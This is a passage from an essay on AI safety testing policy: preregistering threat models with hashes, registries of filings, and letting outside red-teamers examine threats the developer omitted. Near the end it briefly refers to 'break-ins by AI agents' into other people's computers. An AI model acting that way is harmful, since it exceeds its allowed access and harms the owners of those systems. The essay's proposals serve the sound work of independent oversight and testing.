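A developer could file its threat model, thresholds and intended safety claim with an outside body before testing begins. If it only publishes them afterwards, readers can't tell whether it changed the threat model when it saw the results. In simulations by Simmons and colleagues, settling the analysis in advance prevented most of the false positives, and Hong and colleagues registered their main measure for the same reason.

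Registration would have helped in the invented audit of the hijacked accounts. If the developer had registered its threat model in March, dropping the accounts in June would have appeared as an amendment dated a week after the alarming trial, and the auditor could have seen it without the developer's permission. The developer could still have made the change, but would have had to explain it.

A developer can file a threat model without revealing it by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the document. Changing even one word gives a different code, and if the document is long and unpredictable enough, nobody can reconstruct it from the code. An auditor who later receives the document can recalculate the code and confirm that she has the original. The registry would also have to record how many documents the developer filed for each AI model. Otherwise the developer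 could file ten threat models and show her only the one that gave the most favorable results.

Registration can't catch a threat model that was too narrow from the start. A developer may also test a new model many times during training, and so be able to guess the results before registering its threat model. Registering early reduces this problem but makes it more likely that new threats will emerge afterwards. The developer should therefore be free to add threats at any time, and have to give a reason only when it removes or narrows one.

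The EU code comes closest to this arrangement. Developers that sign it give the AI Office their frameworks and any later updates, so officials hold dated copies of the general policy. But they normally receive the report on a particular model around the time the model launches, when the developer already knows the results.

### Letting testers leave the agreed scope

A developer can also give outside testers some time to examine threats they choose themselves. Suppose a threat model omits ten pathways, one of them serious, and the testers have time to try three. If they choose at random, they have a 30 per cent chance of trying the serious one. If different testers do the same for each of the next three AI models, the chance that at least one team tries it rises to 76 per cent (1 − 0.7^4). Good testers should do better than chance, unless they all tend to overlook the same threats.

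Letting testers choose some omitted threats to examine is the closest a developer can come to giving up control of the threat model while still setting most of it. It also discourages deliberate omissions, because the developer can't predict which ones the testers will examine. Testers need the right to publish what they find, subject to redactions for safety. If the developer can veto their report, it can suppress any findings that fall outside its original scope.

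The freedom should cover the choice of threats but not access to other people's computers. The break-ins by AI agents showed why that limit is needed. The freedom should also apply to every developer. The nuclear regulator offered its tougher mock attacks only to plants that volunteered and had already done well, so the plants most likely to fail never faced them.
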